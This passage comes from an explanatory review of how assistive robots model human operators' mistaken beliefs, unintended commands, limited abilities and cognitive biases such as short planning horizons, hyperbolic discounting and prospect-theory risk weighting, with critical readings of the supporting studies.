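This is the soft Bellman equation, which sets the value of a command to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $s'$. The next state comes from $T_\phi$, the operator's internal dynamics model, rather than the real dynamics. $V_i$ is a softened maximum, which is close to the highest Q-value when one command is much better than the rest. Like the maximum-entropy model, this model has no separate β.

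The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, searches for the internal model and Q-values that together make the recorded commands most probable, subject to the soft Bellman equation. This constraint allows a command to have a high Q-value only if the operator could have expected it to lead to a known reward. Without the constraint, the algorithm could give a high Q-value to whatever the operator did and learn nothing about the operator's beliefs.

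In practice, the algorithm minimises a single cost that combines the two requirements:

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,u)} \log P_i(u \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,u} \delta_i(s,u)^2$$

The first term is smaller when the recorded commands are more probable. In the second term, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for violating it. When the state is continuous, the algorithm can't check the equation everywhere, so it checks a random sample of states and commands.

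Once the robot has the internal model, it can use it on tasks whose goals it doesn't know. The operator gives a command, $u_h$, and the internal model predicts the next state that the operator expects. The robot then carries out whichever command comes closest to producing that state in reality:

$$u_{\text{robot}} = \arg\min_u \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\phi(\cdot \mid s,u_h)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,u)\big)$$

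$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the gripper example, the operator pushes left in a mode where that input would move the gripper down, but the robot moves it left.

Here the intent is only the state that the operator wants next. Unlike hindsight optimization, this method doesn't need a list of possible goals, so it can work without knowing whether the operator is reaching for tofu or rice. However, it can't help with planning. If the operator understands the controls perfectly but approaches a mug from the wrong side, the robot will still carry out the bad approach.

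### Why one task is not enough

An algorithm can infer almost nothing about an operator's beliefs from recordings of a single task. Suppose the operator's only task is to reach the top-right corner of a grid. Whichever button they press, the algorithm can explain it by assuming they thought it led straight to that corner. If the recordings also include a task where the target is the bottom-left corner, the algorithm can no longer explain every possible press this way, because one internal model has to account for both sets of commands and the same button can't lead straight to opposite corners.

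Even with several tasks, different internal models may explain the commands equally well. Reddy and colleagues therefore tested a further restriction, the action-intent prior, which assumes that the operator expects something the machine could really do:

$$T_\phi(s' \mid s,u) = \sum_{u'} T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,u')\, f_\phi(u' \mid s,u)$$

The function $f_\phi$ gives the probability that an operator who issues command $u$ would have issued $u'$ if they had understood the machine. Under this model, the operator's only possible error is to confuse one command with another. On a grid with 49 squares and four direction buttons, the operator can then expect one button press to lead to at most four squares from any position, instead of 49.

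This makes learning easier but excludes some plausible beliefs. Someone who ignores inertia expects a moving craft to stop as soon as they release the controls. If no real command stops it that quickly, the prior can't represent that expectation.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated operators of a seven-by-seven grid. One operator confused the buttons' effects in the same way everywhere, and another confused them differently in different parts of the grid. The algorithm learned both sets of beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, but it did much better with the first operator. The action-intent prior helped with the first operator and had mixed effects with the second.

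In a second simulation, the operator steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The algorithm correctly inferred this belief. With assistance, the point tended to go directly to the target.

The same correction helps when a robot learns a reward function. In a third simulation, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed because it assumed that the operator knew the real dynamics. It succeeded when the researchers supplied the internal model that their algorithm had learned. Learning the reward function and the dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first.

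The simulated operators erred in exactly the way the method assumes, so these results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The grid simulations also used 1,000 demonstrations per task, far more than a real operator could provide.

### Twelve people land a spacecraft

The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks. Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, set the game's physics. The algorithm searched 100 random settings of these numbers for those under which the players' commands would have made the most sense.

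Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The assistance for each player used an internal model fitted to the unassisted rounds of all earlier players.

The fitted model described a slower game than the real one, which matched the researchers' observation that unassisted players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground. Assistance significantly increased successful landings (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and significantly reduced crashes (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and the rate of actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute, which steadied the flight.

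The players' ratings, on a seven-point scale, suggest that the assistance worked as intended. Agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 without assistance to 5.25 with it (p < 0.01). Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but not significantly. Players also felt they understood the game's physics better with assistance (6.00 compared with 4.58).

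The study shows clearly that the assistance helped, but it is weaker evidence that false beliefs caused the crashes. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also do better in a slower game and produce commands that suit one. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compared the assistance only with no assistance. A system that simply damped the craft's movements might have done as well.

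The study also did not test whether operators benefit from a model of their own beliefs. Each player's model was fitted to other people, and when the researchers later fitted one to each player's own rounds, they got the same result. The players all seem to have found the game too fast. Operators of an assistive arm may vary more because their impairments and experience differ.

### Fixed beliefs, known physics and known goals

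The method assumes that the operator's beliefs don't change. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a machine but still find it unintuitive. The players' ratings partly support this. Unassisted players tended to disagree that they had improved over time, with an average rating of 3.08, but the average was 5.83 with assistance. If this sense of improvement reflects a change in how they played, a model fitted to unassisted commands may become outdated once assistance begins.

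The robot also needs to know the real dynamics to choose a command that produces the expected state. A game's software provides them exactly. For a robot arm, engineers can usually calculate how the joints will move, but predicting what a fork will do to a slippery piece of tofu is much harder. If the robot's model is wrong, it may replace a good command with a bad one.

The requirement for tasks with known goals looks easier to meet. A therapist could ask a new operator to touch a series of marked targets before using the arm at home. But the algorithm needs the whole reward function for those tasks, not just the target. Suppose an operator takes a detour to keep a full glass away from a laptop, but the reward function includes only the goal of putting the glass on the table. The algorithm then has to attribute the detour to a false belief about the joystick, and it would "correct" a deliberate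 command. According to Reddy and colleagues, the algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but this usually makes the right internal model too hard to find.

The size of the internal models is another limit. In the tasks with continuous movement, they had at most seven adjustable numbers, and the researchers say that larger models would need better ways to rule out wrong explanations. A person's beliefs about seven joints and several control modes could easily require more than seven numbers.

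Operators can also be wrong about the machine's present state, even if they know what every command does. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) extends the approach to these errors by changing what the operator sees rather than the commands. In one experiment with Lunar Lander, the system learned how each player misjudged the craft's tilt, then exaggerated the tilt indicator to compensate. Players then kept the craft more level. They always played without assistance first, so practice could have contributed, but Reddy found that they improved little during the unassisted rounds and sharply when the assistance began.

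### When the operator's command comes out wrong

All of this assumes that operators issue the commands they intend. Gopinath and colleagues, at Northwestern University and the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab in Chicago, criticised Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method for attributing every poor command to a mistaken belief. They developed a model for operators who know the right command but can't reliably produce it.

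Their main example is the sip-and-puff straw, often the only device that people with severe impairments can use. Because it measures only one thing, the operator must constantly switch control modes. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) lists six modes for full control of an arm's position and orientation. The operator both steers and switches modes by breath, so a puff that is slightly too hard can change the mode instead of moving the arm. In an early version of their paper, Gopinath and colleagues also list fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw as causes of unintended commands.

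In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues compared the sip-and-puff straw with a joystick and a set of switches around the head. When they restricted the joystick and head switches to the few commands the straw allows, people performed worse with those two devices, and the differences between all three largely disappeared. This makes it more likely that the lower β values Jain fitted to sip-and-puff users reflected the device rather than the people.

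The model separates three steps. The operator chooses an action, $a$, such as moving forward, then decides on a breath to produce it, $i$, and the device registers a breath, $m$, which may be different. Bayes' rule works backwards from the registered breath to the action:

$$P(a \mid m) \;\propto\; P(a) \sum_i P(m \mid i)\, P(i \mid a)$$

$P(i \mid a)$ describes how well the operator remembers which breath triggers which action, and $P(m \mid i)$ describes how reliably they can produce the breath they intend. The researchers measured both for each person with the picture and breath tests described earlier. $P(a)$ is the probability that the operator would want the action at this point in the task.

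Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff switches modes. The operator chooses the right puff 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. The device registers an intended hard puff as hard 90% of the time, but it also registers an intended soft puff as hard 20% of the time. It therefore registers a hard puff 86.5% of the time when the operator wants to switch modes and 23.5% of the time when they want to move forward. Based on a registered hard puff alone, the operator is much more likely to want to switch modes. But if the path runs straight ahead, so that the operator would want to move forward nine times out of ten, the probability that they wanted to move forward when a hard puff registers is 71%.

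When the most likely action calls for a different breath from the one registered, the robot intervenes if it is sure enough and otherwise lets the command through unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues tried two interventions. Filtering blocks the command, and correction replaces it with the one the operator probably intended.

Ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a point on a screen along set paths, turning it to a required angle on the way. Each person did 36 trials with a 50-second limit, 12 with each of the two kinds of intervention and 12 with none. Correction significantly shortened completion times, raised success rates and lowered perceived workload. Both kinds of intervention kept mode switches in successful trials to the minimum of five, while people without assistance sometimes made three times as many.

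Filtering was the slowest of the three. With only three modes, two switches in the wrong direction have the same effect as one in the right direction, so an unassisted operator could recover by repeating the mistake. Filtering blocked each wrong switch until the operator worked out the right one. People nevertheless rated it more efficient and easier to use than no assistance. The researchers suggest filtering for training, because operators have to learn the right breath, and correction for situations such as crossing a street in a powered wheelchair.

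In this experiment, the robot knew the path and therefore which mode switches were best. It would lack that knowledge in a kitchen, and the sip-and-puff calculation shows that such knowledge can determine how the robot interprets a breath. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit of assistance also shrank when operators were less sure which breath did what. The paper does not report whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment.

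### Real arms and people with spinal cord injuries

A few years later, the Northwestern group removed the need to know the path. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024), the robot predicted where each command would take the arm. If the arm would not hit anything, the robot carried out the command. Otherwise, it treated the command as unintended and estimated what the operator had meant from their previous action, the time since that action and a personal model of their errors. It corrected the command if its confidence in the estimate was high enough and blocked it if not.

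Two people with spinal cord injuries used a sip-and-puff device to take a cup from a shelf with a seven-jointed arm and place it in a confined space. One was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years, and the other a 58-year-old man who enjoyed video games. Each made two attempts with assistance and two without:

| Operator | Assistance | Successes | Collisions | Mode switches | Time (seconds) |
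|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 40 | None | 2 of 2 | 0, 2 | 34, 49 | 119, 167 |
| Woman, 40 | Interface-aware | 2 of 2 | 0, 0 | 33, 61 | 124, 149 |
| Man, 58 | None | 1 of 2 | 5, 6 | 135, 126 | 455, 528 |
| Man, 58 | Interface-aware | 1 of 2 | 0, 0 | 171, 206 | 350, 351 |

The assistance eliminated collisions and shortened the man's average time by almost 30%, but neither person succeeded more often. The absence of collisions is weak evidence for the model of human error, because the robot stopped any command that it predicted would cause a collision. A simple collision detector with no model of the operator might have prevented them too.

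Both participants found the robot obstructive. The tests for building the personal models also caused confusion, because naming the breath that goes with a pictured movement is unlike driving an arm. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues concluded that the tests should resemble real use more closely. Unrealistic tests are a problem for the whole approach, since the robot can only undo an operator's errors if it has measured them accurately. *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation* (2025) is a later journal paper on this kind of assistance, again with case studies involving people with spinal cord injuries.

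Loke and Argall (2025), in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, trained a small neural network on how people use a sip-and-puff device. It infers the intended breath from the pattern of the signal over time, without information about the task, the obstacles or which robot the operator is controlling. In a study, participants with spinal cord injuries again steered a seven-jointed arm. The method reduced collisions, and participants found steering easier and more intuitive with it than without it.

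This supports modelling unintended commands better than the two case studies do. Since the inference doesn't depend on knowing where the obstacles are, the reduction in collisions is more likely to come from interpreting the operator's breath correctly. The evidence doesn't show that the same approach would work for a trembling hand on a joystick, where the operator can err by any amount in any direction rather than mistake one of four breaths for another.

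Tests with the intended users remain uncommon. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) had 20 non-disabled people test a new way of mapping an operator's inputs to an assistive robot's movements. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) surveyed people with severe motor disabilities and their families, friends and medical professionals, but had people without motor impairments try the robot. Such studies can show that a control system is easy to use, but their participants may not make the errors that these human models are supposed to explain.

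### Motions the operator could not have shown

Operators also have limits that can't be detected from any single command. Someone carrying coffee with a robot arm may tilt the cup because they lack the joystick skill to keep it level, even though they know what the controls do and issue the commands they intend.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, define a person's choice set as the motions that the person is able to demonstrate. Their robot learns a reward function from demonstrations, using the noisy-rational model for complete trajectories, and compares each demonstration with the other motions in the choice set. Most earlier methods included every motion that the robot could physically make, so they treated an operator's failure to keep a cup level, for example, as deliberate.

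For example, suppose the robot is deciding whether the operator wants to save the coffee or spill it, and gives each a starting probability of 50%. The reward is the fraction saved in the first case and the fraction spilled in the second, and β is 5. The operator's best effort spills 75%. If the robot assumes that the operator could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the probability that they want to spill rises to 92%. If it knows that they could only have spilled 75% or 100%, the probability that they want to save the coffee rises to 78%. If it assumes that they could only have spilled 75%, both probabilities stay at 50%.

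Jonnavittula and Losey argue that a robot's estimate of the choice set, the behaviors the operator is able to produce, will never be exact and so should err toward being too small. They prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the operator's abilities becomes certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. A robot that has learned nothing can still ask for help or wait for more evidence.

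The proof assumes that operators always give the best demonstration they can. If they make random errors, the guarantee can fail. In the coffee example, suppose the operator could also have spilled only 50%. A robot that considered this option would find the demonstration equally consistent with both aims and remain 50% sure of each. A robot that left it out would be 78% sure that the operator wanted to save the coffee. Underestimating people's abilities can therefore make a robot overconfident too, especially about someone who was careless or wanted the cup to tilt.

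The robot can't rely on operators to reveal the limits of their abilities, because they try to give good demonstrations and rarely show bad ones. If an operator can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the probability of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot generate alternatives that the operator could probably have managed. The robot adds small random errors to the demonstrated motion, and looks for similar motions that need fewer commands and others in which the commands change less. It assumes the operator's real demonstration was better than these for a reason, and infers the reward function from the difference.

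The first tests used simulated operators with built-in limits, including one who could see only a short distance and another who had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The robot recovered the intended reward function better than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything. The robot that made this assumption tended to be overconfident.

Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to demonstrate three tasks on a seven-jointed arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The researchers made each task impossible to do properly. In the first, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. In the second, random movements disturbed the arm while the student stacked a marker. In the third, the student could not rotate the gripper to get around an obstacle. The new method estimated the reward function more accurately than a robot that allowed for every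 possible motion or one that considered only random variations of the demonstration. Students also rated what the robot learned with the new method significantly higher (p < 0.01).

These results come from real people, but the researchers chose both the goals and the limits, so they knew the students wanted to do better than they could. In a home, the robot would have to distinguish a person who can't keep the cup level from one who doesn't mind spilling a little. Someone also has to tune the method's settings, and Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right values may depend on the robot's surroundings.

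## Explaining errors by limited foresight, attitudes to risk and guesses about the robot

An operator with a steady hand and a good understanding of the controls can still choose badly. People often look only a few moves ahead, give too much weight to unlikely disasters, or misjudge what their partner is about to do. Like a skewed joystick, these habits push choices in one direction, so their effects don't average out. Psychologists and economists have described several of them precisely enough to write as equations, and some researchers want to include those equations in robots' models of people.

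### Biases as changes to a planning rule

The starting point is the Bellman update, a calculation that finds the value of every state for someone who plans perfectly:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_u \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,u)\,\big[R(s,u,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the value of state $s$ after $i$ rounds of the calculation, and $T(s' \mid s,u)$ is the probability that command $u$ leads to state $s'$. As in the soft Bellman equation, each command is worth its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but here the best command alone determines the current state's new value. All values start at zero. After $i$ rounds they include rewards up to $i$ steps away, and a perfectly rational planner continues until the values stop changing.

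Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, changed one part of this update at a time to simulate people with different biases:

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | Stop after $h$ rounds |
| General impatience | Lower $\gamma$ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace $R + \gamma V_i(s')$ with $\dfrac{R + V_i(s')}{1 + kV_i(s')}$ |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability $T$ to the power $n$, then rescale |
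| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each $T$ by $e^{\omega(R + \gamma V_i(s'))}$, then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Replace $R$ with $\log(1+R)$ for gains and $-c\log(1-R)$ for losses |
| Judging an experience by its best moment | Replace $R + \gamma V_i(s')$ with the larger of $R$ and $(1-m)R + mV_i(s')$ |
| Random noise | Replace the maximum with an average that favours better commands exponentially |

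Illusion of control and optimism both distort what the operator expects to happen. Suppose a grasp works 80% of the time. An operator with an illusion of control ($n = 2$) expects it to work 94% of the time. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an optimist with $\omega = 1$ expects 92%. The two biases have opposite effects when a grasp works only 20% of the time. The illusion of control makes the more likely outcome seem more certain, so an operator with this bias expects success only 6% of the time, while the optimist expects it 40%.

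These are false beliefs about the machine, like the ones that Reddy, Dragan and Levine inferred from players' commands. But here the researcher fixes the form of the belief in advance and estimates only one number. This requires little data, but the model can't represent an operator whose mistake has some other form.

### A near bin and a far bin

Suppose an operator is clearing a table with a robot arm. A near bin is two moves to the left and a far bin is six moves to the right. Putting an object in the near bin is worth 1 to the operator and putting it in the far bin is worth 3, with no discounting. The operator plans only three moves ahead.

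In the Bellman update, the near bin's reward reaches the arm's position after two rounds and the far bin's reward after six. The operator stops after three, so the far bin's reward doesn't affect their choice. They go left to the near bin, although they would have preferred the result of going right to the far one.

Suppose a robot applies the noisy-rational model to complete trips, with β = 1. It is given the value of the near bin and treats the far bin as equally likely to be worth 3 or nothing. If the far bin were worth 3, the operator would choose the near one only 12% of the time, because $e^1/(e^1+e^3) \approx 0.12$. If it were worth nothing, they would choose the near one 73% of the time. After one trip to the near bin, the robot assigns a probability of 86% to the operator not valuing the far bin. After three such trips the probability is 99.6%, even though the operator does value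 the far bin.

A robot that knew about the three-move horizon would expect the operator to go left 73% of the time whether or not they valued the far bin, so its estimate that they valued it would stay at 50% after the trips. Modelling the bias correctly prevents a false conclusion here, but it doesn't reveal what the operator wants. To learn more, the robot would need to see the operator start closer to the far bin. If the arm were three moves from it and the operator still turned away, the estimate would fall to 9%. Chan and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, in which a short-sighted person takes a small reward because the larger one is out of view.

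People probably don't stop planning at a fixed distance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment by Huys and colleagues in which models with a shortened horizon explained people's choices better than a model with a full one. It also cites 2016 work by Keramati and colleagues in which a mixture of planning depths fitted people better than any single depth. The 2026 method therefore assumes one reward function, a set of policies that plan to different depths, and weights on those policies that change with the situation. Each policy adds a learned estimate of what lies beyond its horizon. An operator who had used the far bin before might then go right without planning all six moves, because they remember that going right tends to turn out well. The cited experiments used laboratory choice tasks, so they are weak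 evidence of how far ahead people look when they steer a seven-joint arm.

A human model can also include limited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests whether a robot could ignore it and still describe behaviour well by choosing a suitable reward function. The researchers generated 100 drives by a simulated driver who paid uneven attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They then fitted a model of a fully attentive driver, adjusting its rewards, noise, rate of random choices and discount rate together. In the scenario they chose, no combination of these settings described the driving well. This result, from one scenario with a simulated driver, shows only that a flexible reward function cannot always make up for a missing bias.

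### People who change their minds on the way

Hyperbolic discounting describes impatience that leads people to abandon their own plans. A reward that is $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they switch to the $100. Ordinary discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay, never produces such a switch.

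The hyperbolic update in the table doesn't produce this change of mind either. Under this update, the inverse of a reward's value is $1/r + kd$, where $r$ is the reward and $d$ is the delay. Waiting an extra 30 days adds the same amount to the inverse for both sums, so their order stays the same. To model people who change their minds, the robot has to represent both how their future choices look to them now and how those choices will look when the time comes.

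Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this by attaching a delay to every step of the plan:

$$Q_d(s,u) = \frac{R(s,u)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',u')\big]$$

The person chooses what to do now by the noisy-rational formula, using the values at $d = 0$. Naive and sophisticated planners differ in how they predict their next choice, $u'$. A naive planner assumes they will still see things as they do today, so they predict $u'$ from the values at a delay of $d+1$. A sophisticated planner knows that the temptation will be stronger when it is near, so they predict $u'$ from the values at a delay of zero.

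In the study's grid world, somebody walks to lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. The shortest way to the café passes a doughnut shop. A naive planner who prefers the café takes that route, but gives in to temptation and eats at the doughnut shop. A sophisticated planner with the same preferences foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

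Given such a route, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to find how well it is explained by many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, discount rates, noise levels and planner types. From the walk that ends in the doughnut shop, it infers that the person either chooses very erratically or is naive. If they are naive, they must like the café more than the doughnuts, because they set out for it, but only a little more, because they did not walk past the doughnut shop.

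In another case, the person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 59% that they prefer the café. A version without the time-inconsistent planners inferred that they prefer doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of people who saw the same routes. In one experiment, 120 participants saw the walker choose the café twice, then rated four explanations of a new route. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or, when the walker went the long way round, to avoiding it. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing the walker's earlier choices. They mostly suggested that the walker didn't know which places were open or simply liked the place they ended up in. Temptation was the third most common explanation, and the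 algorithm's top three explanations were the same.

The third experiment showed 50 people the two doughnut trips and the café trip, and 54% of them concluded that the walker preferred the café. This is close to the algorithm's 59%, but it is the share of people who gave that answer, while the algorithm's figure is how confident a single observer should be. The researchers' margin of error of 7 points either way also includes an even split. The other two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation and false beliefs rather than by random error.

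None of the experiments can show that the inferences are correct, because the walker was invented and had no real preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as one priority for later work. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses how much of a reward function an observer could recover from naive and sophisticated planners, and from resolute ones, who stick to their original plan.

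Hyperbolic discounting probably matters less for a three-second reach than for a meal. Someone using a feeding arm might start toward the salad and then veer toward the chips beside it. A noise model would average the two movements, while a hyperbolic discounting model would explain the change as temptation. The discounting model treats the undiscounted preference, for salad, as the real one, so a robot that acted on it would steer the operator away from the chips they were now asking for.

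### Overweighting rare events

Operators often can't be sure what their choices will lead to. The noisy-rational model values each choice by its expected reward, which is the sum of each possible outcome's reward times its probability. People don't seem to weigh outcomes this way. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people's choices under risk depart from the expected reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built this theory into a robot's model of the human.

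Prospect theory distorts both parts of the calculation. A value function changes the rewards:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\eta} & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\eta'} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

Exponents below 1 make the difference between 100 and 110 feel smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. When λ is above 1, losses hurt more than gains of the same size please. A weighting function changes the probabilities:

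$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

When $c$ is below 1, the model gives too much weight to rare events and too little to common ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $c$ at 0.69 for losses, which makes a 5% risk count like 11% and a 95% risk like 85%. If an option has several outcomes, the model applies the weighting to cumulative probabilities, starting from the most extreme gain or loss. Kwon and colleagues then put the distorted total into the noisy-rational formula in place of the expected reward, so their model includes random errors as well as biased ones.

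Their first test was an online survey about driving. Thirty people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Accelerating meant a $500 fine if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was either 95% or 5%. Some questions had an eight-second limit, and the researchers varied how clearly they stated the odds. Most participants chose to stop in every condition, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5%. When the options differed greatly in expected reward, participants picked the better one 93% of the time.

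The prospect-theory model matched these choices more closely than the noisy-rational model did. It scored −5.7, against −3.3 for the noisy-rational model (p < 0.001), on a logarithmic measure of the gap between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better. The whole difference came from the questions with a 5% chance of a red light, since the models did equally well at 95%, where stopping was the right choice.

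This comparison was almost bound to favour prospect theory. With two options, the noisy-rational model can't predict that most people will choose the worse one, and at most it predicts an even split. Prospect theory has extra parameters that can fit a majority for either option, and the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to. The significance tests appear to compare 30 sampled versions of each model rather than different people. The survey also can't show that people overestimated the risk, because somebody who dislikes running red lights for reasons other than the fine would stop too.

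A second pair of studies used a seven-jointed arm that helped people stack cups. The person and the robot worked side by side rather than sharing control of one machine, but the robot still had to infer what its partner wanted. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority preferred the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 on the same measure and the noisy-rational model −1.3.

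Ten people then stacked cups with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that predicted their choices using the noisy-rational model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They built the stable tower in 75% of these trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup that the person was about to take. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). People also rated this robot as more efficient (p < 0.05) and tended to prefer it, though the preference was just short of significant.

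This shows that predicting a partner's choice correctly makes a practical difference, but not that prospect theory explains the choice. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates, the theory predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. It overweights the 20% chance of success to 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the sure 20 points worth 14.0. The robot predicted the stable tower because Kwon and colleagues had fitted the parameters to people's choices. A robot that had counted how often people built each tower would have reached for the same cups.

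A maze game with 17 people is a fairer test, because the researchers fitted each player's parameters on one maze and scored the predictions on another. Players could see the rewards in two versions of a maze, but knew only that they had a 95% chance of being in the first and a 5% chance of being in the second. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Yet 15 of the 17 took a safe reward of about 0.9 to avoid a 5% risk of losing 10, even though the risky path was worth more on average. Overweighting a 5% chance explains both choices, which a simple liking or dislike of risk can't. Tversky and Kahneman's original parameter values give the right predictions here. Prospect theory predicted behaviour in the new maze better than the noisy-rational model did (p < 0.05).

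Kwon and colleagues point out that a robot with little data could overfit the extra parameters, and that it has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. Except in the maze, they tested only single choices. An operator carrying a glass past a laptop makes hundreds of small choices, each with a slightly different risk that nobody has specified.

### Risk at the handle of a robot

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, comes closer to shared control because the person and the robot moved the same handle. Ten people tried to reach a target 25 cm away in half a second. The robot either pushed the handle toward the target or pushed it sideways with 80% of the greatest force the person could hold. A screen showed the chance of a sideways push, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax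 or brace against the push.

Five people braced almost every time, whatever the risk. The other five braced more often as the risk rose. When the risk was 10%, they typically braced less than 10% of the time, and when it was 90%, more than half of them braced more than 90% of the time. This is the reverse of Kwon and colleagues' weighting function, in which people take small risks too seriously.

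It may not involve misjudged probabilities at all. Bracing takes effort. If success is worth 1, failure −1 and the effort costs $C$, the model that Lin and colleagues fitted comes down to

$$P(\text{brace}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,2w(p) - C\,]\big)}$$

With an effort cost of 1.2, roughly what the researchers found in people who responded to the odds, a perfectly rational person would always brace when the risk was above 60% and never when it was below. That person would therefore "under-react" to a 10% risk and "over-react" to a 90% one. If people perceive probabilities correctly, $w(p) = p$ and the formula is both an ordinary noisy-rational model and an ordinary logistic regression. A logistic regression that the researchers fitted described the choices about as well as prospect theory did. The prospect-theory parameters also changed considerably when the fitting started from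 different values, so the study gives no reason to prefer the more complicated model.

The pilot study's clearest finding is that people differed a lot. Half hardly responded to the odds, so a single set of risk parameters for everybody would have been wrong for one group or the other.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, along with users who compared pairs of its actions, each with a range of possible outcomes. Some users weighed the outcomes by prospect theory and others by expected reward. When users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed it made better choices in new scenes than one that assumed expected reward. The expected-reward learner seems to have accounted for the fear of rare collisions by distorting the rewards it learned. When users followed expected reward, the expected-reward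 learner did better, because the other learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient. Which learner a robot should use therefore depends on how real operators choose, and the study leaves tests with people to future work.

### Planning against a guess about the robot

One of the participants who always braced told Lin and colleagues, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance". In shared control, the best command depends on what the robot will do, so an operator who guesses wrongly about the robot will choose the wrong command even if they otherwise plan well.

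Level-k reasoning models such guesses by assuming that each side plans against a less sophisticated version of the other. Suppose an operator and a robot push a load together across a gap of length 1. Each chooses its push to minimise the square of the remaining gap plus the squares of the two pushes. Each side's best push is then half the gap the other leaves. A level-1 operator ignores the robot and pushes 0.5, to which the robot's best response is 0.25. A level-2 operator expects that help and pushes 0.375, to which the robot's best response is 0.3125. A level-3 operator pushes about 0.344. As the level rises, both pushes approach one third, the Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its push alone.

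A robot that assumes perfect rationality would push one third from the start. Paired with a level-1 operator, it would push too hard, and the operator's push would look like a mistake even though it is the best push for somebody who thinks they are working alone. Few levels are needed in this example because the pushes at levels 1 and 2 differ by 0.125, but those at levels 2 and 3 differ by only 0.031, and higher levels are even harder to tell apart.

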